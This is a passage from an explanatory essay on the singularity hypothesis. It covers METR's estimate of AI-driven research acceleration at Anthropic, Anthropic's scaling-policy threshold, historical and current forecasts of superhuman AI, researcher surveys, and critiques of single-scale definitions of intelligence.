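Anthropic reached similar conclusions when it assessed its models in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published with the model, rates the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and describes its effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Anthropic was assessing its own model, but METR's outside tests produced findings consistent with Anthropic's.

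### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR examined more directly whether better models were arriving sooner at Anthropic. Its team worked from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also interviewed roughly 15 employees.

For the main estimate, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

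The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests go into it. Different ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The other companies may have sped up less than Anthropic. They may also have had better models that METR could not see, since it had inside access only to Anthropic.

Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the public had not yet seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training the most recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. With these internal models included, it is much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points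 out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at public models could argue this.

Anthropic's progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as buying chips more quickly, hiring better people or having a run of good ideas. METR is confident that chips were not the cause, because the computing power for training had not been growing faster than before. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. This calculation is rough, because the causes may multiply one another's effects, but it matters for judging whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

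Employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those who used the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

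METR has long distrusted such surveys. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The AI tools in that trial are now far out of date, but the result shows how badly people can judge their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of how staff used a model. It objected to the sample size and to how the company framed the questions, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

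The new study has a serious weakness of its own because outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where it had relied on redacted evidence. The report adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.

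Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, and also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

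According to Mowshowitz, the hidden parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. This is probably the most regrettable gap, because whether a shortage of chips will stop the feedback is one of the main open questions about an intelligence explosion. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

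The index could also mislead in either direction. Most of its tasks are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on such tasks, so the index may overstate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a return to the normal pace. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If they do, progress may accelerate further.

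### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. One of its thresholds concerns dramatic acceleration in AI progress, defined, according to Enter.co's *Anthropic*, as a doubling of the baseline rate of improvement that is plausibly attributable to AI. If the company crosses this threshold, it is supposed to look for ambitious and perhaps unconventional ways to reach an unprecedented level of security, and to keep complete oversight of what happens inside the company.

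Anthropic's statements about this threshold over the autumn seem to contradict one another. In September, it found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. On 2 November, it warned investors in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold.

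The September finding concerned progress that had already happened, the system card concerned a single model, and the prospectus concerned what Anthropic expected to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment of 10 November, in which the company determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The warning of 2 November likewise referred to internal estimates and future models. Zinner says that both documents can be true.

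Mowshowitz objects that METR's estimate refers to Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and he considers the two reasonably close in capability. He argues that if Model 4 was helping to nearly double the pace of progress, Anthropic had no good grounds for confidence that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold. His argument is weaker because METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic had also admitted that it was uncertain. But the objection exposes a problem with the rule. The acceleration comes from a series of models and from the people who learn to use them, so there may be no clear answer to whether one particular model has crossed the threshold.

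Others think Anthropic may have crossed it earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the study and the policy, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

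METR's estimates are too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic passed the threshold in July, in October or not at all. If the threshold requires the total pace to double, the estimate of 1.9 is just below it. If AI alone has to account for the doubling, the estimate of about 1.7 is further below. The confidence interval for the total runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true pace could easily be on either side of a doubling.

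The company's decision to act on its expectations also makes sense because a warning based only on past scores would probably come late. A change in an index's growth rate only becomes visible after several new models, by which time the faster progress has been under way for months. In the prospectus, the company admitted that it had previously failed to identify or appreciate a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The estimates illustrate the delay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its later estimate was 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9 in early November.

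According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. There are reasons to be suspicious of the prospectus, since investors might read this warning as a promise, and companies list many unlikely dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the filing is better evidence than a podcast remark. METR reached a similar estimate after looking at the company's data, although Anthropic chose what the public could see of the data.

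Even a sustained doubling of the pace of progress would be far from an intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, the pace doubles when feedback is only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. No one has shown that the feedback will stay at its present strength. Anthropic's threshold works as an early warning because it would be reached before people become unnecessary.

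In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successor. He announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

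Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. The company also decides for itself what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts.

These measures will make the acceleration harder to track. If the index rises more slowly in early 2027, AI research may have hit a bottleneck, or Anthropic may just have started training later. Outsiders would need the real training dates to tell the difference. The 14-day rule could help in principle, because the company could compare research with and without its newest model. But two weeks is very short, and safety research, which can use the new model throughout, may differ too much from capability research to serve as a control.

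### Does it show in the economy?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what trends would appear in economic statistics if computers were about to set off explosive growth. His answer depends on how easily companies can replace other inputs, such as labour, with information technology. If they can do so easily and computing keeps getting cheaper, productivity should grow faster and faster, and a growing share of national income should go to the owners of capital rather than workers.

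Nordhaus tested predictions like these against economic data, mostly from the United States, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth had not accelerated. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still have been about a century away. His data predate ChatGPT, so the results are out of date, but economists could apply the same tests to newer figures.

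National growth figures are a crude way to detect whether AI is speeding up its own development. The American economy grew by 2.8% in 2024, about normal for the past half-century, but that was before most of the acceleration METR found. Before output rises much, faster research at an AI company also has to lead to better products, and other companies have to reorganise their work around them. A strong feedback loop in AI research could therefore exist for some time before Nordhaus's tests detected it.

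Anthropic's finances show how much an AI company can grow before the effect is visible in national economic growth. Enter.co, citing Bloomberg and CNBC, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, or roughly 0.2% of an American economy of about $30 trillion. Even if every dollar had been new American output, it would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to the national growth rate. The real contribution is smaller, because some customers are abroad and some of the money replaces other spending.

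Another twelvefold increase would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $800 billion a year, close to 3% of the economy, which would be easy to notice. That increase may not happen. Mowshowitz notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

Spending on AI could also raise growth directly. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases, mostly of computing capacity, and building data centres adds to national output during construction, whether or not the models that run in them turn out to be useful. A rise in growth would therefore not be enough to pass Nordhaus's tests. Productivity, especially how much companies produce from a given amount of labour and equipment, is a better measure to watch because a building boom alone would not raise it for long.

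## When do forecasters expect it, and how have earlier dates fared?

The forecasters who made the news in late 2026 gave dates of 2027 and 2028. But people have been predicting dates for superhuman machines since the 1960s, and several of those dates have passed.

In 1965 Good wrote that somebody would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the failure is forgivable because he had claimed only better than even odds. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a firmer prediction the same year. He wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but by 1985 they could not.

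In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that supercomputers would have enough computing power for human-level intelligence by 2010. He put the requirement at about ten trillion operations a second, which supercomputers passed around 2000. He was right by his own estimate, but no human-level mind appeared on those machines, and his hardware claim can't be tested because nobody knows how much computation a mind needs. In 1998 he moved his dates to 2040 for human-level AI and 2050 for intelligence far beyond it.

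Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is still four years away. He also wrote that people would have the "technological means" to create such an intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. That prediction can't be tested, because nobody can tell whether the means exist until somebody uses them successfully.

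Kurzweil has been the most consistent forecaster. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Both predictions are still open. The 2029 prediction is at least partly testable, since he has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass for human in a long conversation by then. The 2045 prediction would be hard to judge even in 2046, because it includes an irreversible change in human life.

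### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. Success also attracts money and talent, so the growth rate itself rises. In a 2001 essay he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the first decade of this century brings twenty years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the second brings forty, and the tenth brings 10,240. The total is 20,460 years, which he rounds to the often-quoted "20,000 years of progress" in one century.

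Kurzweil dated the singularity by projecting the growth of computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 operations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases would add 10^35 operations a second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chose 2045 because he thought a gap that large would mark a profound break. The date therefore depends on his choice of threshold as well as on the projected growth. By his own figures, machines would overtake humanity's total in the early 2030s, and a threshold of a thousand or a million times that total would have given an earlier singularity.

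Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near a ceiling. In his view, people who see an exponential are looking at the lower part of an S-curve. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, growth falls short of an exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 50% below at the halfway point. No one could spot a 1% shortfall in noisy historical data, so forecasters cannot detect the ceiling from the data until growth is well on its way there.

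Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one levels off, another takes over, and that a chain of S-curves can add up to exponential growth. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the price of a calculation fell throughout. This is strong evidence about computing but weaker evidence about technology in general, because a successor has to exist and be worth paying for. Airliners, for example, got much faster until the jets of the 1960s, but today's fly no faster.

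Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the first life on Earth to the personal computer, using logarithmic scales to show how long ago each one happened and how long the next took to arrive. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present. Critics object that he could choose what counted as a milestone, and that this choice creates the line. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that a chart of this kind puts the singularity near the present no matter when it is drawn.

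Suppose, for example, that people remember one great event from about 1,000 years ago, one from 100, one from 10 and one from last year. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, so events seem to be accelerating towards the present. But somebody in 1700 with the same kind of memory would have seen the same acceleration towards 1700. Recent events seem more numerous because people haven't yet forgotten the minor ones.

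Kurzweil's defence was that he had used fifteen separate lists of milestones, from encyclopaedias, museums and scientists. That answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but not Kelly's objection, because people of roughly the same era wrote all the lists. Kelly's objection doesn't apply to the computing figures, which measure something definite and don't depend on what anyone remembers. In his 2011 answer to Paul Allen, Kurzweil compared his law to those of thermodynamics: nobody can predict where one gas molecule will go, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. The analogy is fair for an industry with a century of steady price data, but it doesn't help determine how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces, and both his dates depend on that.

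### One survey, two dates 56 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has been surveying AI researchers since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It was 2042 in the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

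Respondents who estimated when machines could automate every occupation gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply in 2042, they should be able to automate every occupation by then too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. People may think of abstract "tasks" in one case and of actual nurses and judges in the other. The two wordings produced dates 56 years apart, a larger difference than the 19-year shift in the forecast over eight years of progress in AI.

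Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, before nearly all the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. The previous round had 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls its methods substantially stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers, partly because of its efforts against non-response bias. That may be true, but the latest round's low response rate still leaves room for such bias.

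The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

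Those dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, is giving it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The date by which she gives it a 50% chance overall must be later.

In July 2026, the estimates on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to contribute, were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had contributed to the first estimate and 1,900 to the second. The weak version is a single system that can pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and master an old video game. The stronger version must, among other things, direct a robot that assembles a model car. Part of the four-year difference is therefore due to robotics,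 which an intelligence explosion in software might not need.

### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research accelerates into an intelligence explosion during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028. The two can differ because one year can be more likely than any other while most of the probability lies after it. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Many readers nonetheless took the title as the group's central estimate.

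The group has since revised its dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, partly because the group expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

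Some of that change came from new measurements and the rest from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates moved only slightly.

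After METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. A company with such a system would rather have no human researchers than have the best in the world but no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

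They used several methods. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about its parameters. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and engineers' own reports of how much faster they work point to mid-2028. These dates are close, but much of the data comes from Anthropic, which redacted a lot of the evidence behind METR's report. If Anthropic is unrepresentative or its figures are misleading, several of these methods would be wrong at once.

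The earliest date, February 2027, comes from their main model and deserves the least trust. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that, in November 2026, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure the group takes from METR's study. The forecasters kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not reach 1.7. The median date in the remaining futures is February 2027, or somewhat later if they must also match a slower pace in May. This method is sound if the model is sound, but a model that gave the 1.7 figure such a low probability may have the wrong structure, and its few matching futures might then match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but say they could not reach strong conclusions.

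thezvi considered the same milestone and put its chance in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

Naam disagrees more fundamentally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October, he reports, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would imply. He attributes the gap to test designers, who need tasks that a program can mark and so leave out the mess of ordinary work. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts that take a horizon directly from the chart.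 It counts less against the November forecast, which relied most on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. However, METR based that estimate on test scores too, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released enough detail.

In October, Clark moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement forward by a year. He had favoured 2028 but now thinks it more likely to "become possible in 2027", according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). One of his reasons is TasteVal, a test of "research taste" from a group called P-Zero Research. It gives AI eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data, and compares the results with those of 24 human experts. Scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The test is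 small, though, and NDTV notes that it covers designing experiments and reading the results but not choosing the problem. Clark's other reason is recent mathematical work by AI that strikes him as creative.

He also co-wrote a paper that the University of Cambridge's AI science and policy programme published on 28 September. His 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who did much to found modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. All 22 wrote in a personal capacity. They expect that within two years AI could do most AI research projects that now take months, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

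Some models in the paper suggest that progress could become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This forecast starts from full automation and gives no calendar date for it. Adding it to the two-year estimate would mean assuming that automating most months-long projects amounts to automating everything. The paper calls on governments to require companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and to develop ways of slowing an intelligence explosion before one starts.

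| Forecaster | Event | Date given | Condition or complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (answers from 2024) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 (50%) | 2098 when the question is about occupations |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | AI beats top professionals in non-physical jobs | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Assumes that it happens before 2100 |
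| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 | Includes robotics |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI researchers make human ones unnecessary | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Clark (October 2026) | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely 2027 than before | "Possible" is weaker than "under way" |
| The 22 authors (September 2026) | AI does most months-long AI research projects | About 2028 | An explosion would be a further step |

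None of these events is the singularity as Ulam, Good, Vinge or Kurzweil defined it. A superhuman AI researcher is the start of Good's loop, while the other milestones concern what AI can do or how much of the research it does. Much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 would therefore remain even if everyone agreed about how fast AI was improving, because the forecasts are for different events. Some of it would disappear, because thezvi and the AI Futures Project disagree about the same event in the same year.

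The forecasters at the early end also have a lot in common. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world whose premises remain hotly contested. The group's most extreme fears used to be about a time perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years. When several members of such a group move their forecasts earlier in the same fortnight after reading the same report, their changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

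### What researchers think of an explosion

In a survey published in 2017, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about the intelligence explosion. The survey presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Half of respondents thought this argument unlikely to be broadly correct (24% "unlikely", 26% "quite unlikely"), 21% said "about even", and 29% thought it likely (17% "likely", 12% "quite likely"). The 22 authors' figure of a tenfold speed-up in eighteen months is a faster version of an argument that most respondents did not find convincing nine years earlier.

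In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This was probably the survey that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October, which had a matching result. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of respondents to the Cybernews survey wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace.

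The first two groups add up to 54.9%, but Cybernews questioned only 103 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so "more than half" could easily be less than half of the field. Playtech gives no response rate, which matters more than the sample size because researchers who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its dangers. Participants had written or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that were not peer-reviewed.

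The survey described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% of respondents said that this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% never. Those who said it already existed can't all have meant a process that runs without people, since people still choose the goals and check the results, even at Anthropic. Some may have been thinking of systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own software but not its language model. Just over 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible.

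The answers about AGI show a similar spread. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said it still required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least about a sixth of the sample must have said both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough. The timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict. In a 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which TechSpot reported, 76% thought that adding more computing power and data to current models was unlikely to lead to AGI.

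Support for going slower predates 2026. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. That is a milder position than wanting a slowdown, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether opinion has shifted. The AI Impacts surveys are better for tracking change because they repeat their questions. The median researcher's probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so the figures themselves deserve little trust, but the increase suggests that worry was growing well before the events of 2026.

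### How much a date is worth

The earliest forecasters were too optimistic, but more recently experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. They expected a score of about 13%, and the best model reached 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded that its own median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

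Because forecasts have erred in both directions, the right correction is to widen the range, not to shift every forecast a few years earlier or later. The AI Futures Project moved its estimates later by years in December 2025, earlier by more than a year in April and earlier again in November. Each revision had sensible reasons. But if new evidence can move a careful forecaster's date by a year or more within a few months, the current date is not reliable to within a year.

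Failed forecasts are also weaker evidence against the hypothesis than against the method that produced them. Good's missed forecast is evidence against guessing from general optimism about computers, but it has little bearing on a measurement of how fast Anthropic's models improved in 2026. Such measurements are better evidence than Good, Vinge or Moravec had. Their weakness is the inference from test scores to the replacement of researchers, which nobody has a track record of making because that replacement has never happened.

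The forecast for 2027 is the earliest in the table, but we may never be able to test it clearly. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has already announced that it will start training its next model at least six weeks late. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the start of 2028, the forecasters and their critics could reasonably disagree about whether that assumption had failed or six weeks was too short to matter.

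## Does the idea mistake intelligence for the whole of mind?

The forecasts in the previous section concern what machines will be able to do. Their evidence is repaired software, proved theorems and finished research tasks, which would look the same whether or not the machines felt anything, wanted anything or cared about anyone. Some critics therefore think the singularity hypothesis starts with a mistake about minds. They say AI researchers picked out problem-solving, one of many things a mind does, called it intelligence, and then treated its growth as the growth of a mind.

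The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter (2014), in *The Grand Analogy*, argues that a mind has two equally important functions, doing and being, while a machine is only for doing. A person sitting quietly and solving no problem may still be miserable, exalted or simply conscious. Making a machine prove theorems a thousand times faster does not give it any such state. In a Commentary essay the same year, he gave the name "roboticism" to the view that "computers are the measure of all men", as National Review quotes him.

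Other critics say AI research also leaves out the body, motivation and social understanding. When a good nurse sees that a patient is frightened, she uses her eyes and hands, remembers being frightened herself and wants him to feel better. A model that makes the right diagnosis has matched only part of what she does.

People draw three conclusions from this critique. The first is that machines without bodies or feelings cannot be generally intelligent, which would make the singularity hypothesis false for the kind of AI that companies now build. The second is that such machines can be intelligent but will lack what matters about minds. In that case the hypothesis may be true, and the question is whether the resulting future would be worth having. The third is that machines with no drives of their own would be harmless. Each conclusion needs its own argument, and evidence for one can count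 against another.

### What the usual definition leaves out

AI researchers separated problem-solving from the rest of the mind very early. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machines through written conversation, which he said drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Time's *Encounters with the Archgenius*, an article about Gelernter, says this set aside the question of whether it matters that a brain is part of a body. A few years later, IBM researchers led by Gelernter's father, Herbert, took a similar attitude when they built a program that excelled at school geometry.

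Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known precise definition of intelligence. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they summarized what definitions by psychologists and others had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the sentence into a formula. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. Let V be the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces that environment. The agent's intelligence is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all the environments that a computer could in principle produce.

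The factor 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so the same performance counts 128 times as much in the simpler one. An agent that can only play chess does well in very few of the infinitely many environments in the sum. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment, but Legg and Hutter hope that practical tests can approximate it.

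The formula doesn't describe how the agent works inside. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", and they accept that an absurdly large table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Consciousness, emotion and creativity affect their measure only if they change what the agent achieves. Legg and Hutter add that they are not denying that such things exist.

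Goals are also separate from intelligence in this framework, because the reward comes from outside the agent. If the agent controlled its own rewards, the perfect strategy would be to give itself the maximum forever, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs.

The critics are therefore right that the definition leaves out feeling and motivation, but the omission is deliberate and less complete than it looks. If comforting a child or negotiating with a rival requires emotions, an agent without them would do badly in environments that contain children or rivals, and its score would fall. Legg and Hutter also describe a result that would support their critics, though nobody has proved it. If no feasible machine could score above a certain level, and people do, human minds would have to contain something that no computer can reproduce, perhaps consciousness.

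### Is there one scale of intelligence?

Some critics object to giving every agent a single score. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter write, "There is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing." They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from a living body that must eat, sleep and belong, while an AI model has no needs and no stake in anything. They concede that a model beats almost everyone at some jobs, such as programming, drawing up contracts and telling patients about a diagnosis with empathy, but say it is hopeless at other things a child can manage. They think it makes no sense to ask whether humans or AI models are more intelligent.

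*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that any overall intelligence score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets, and that no choice of weights is the right one. The paper explains that this matters for an intelligence explosion because a chart of exponentially growing intelligence needs a vertical axis, and if nobody can rank minds from less to more intelligent, there is nothing to plot.

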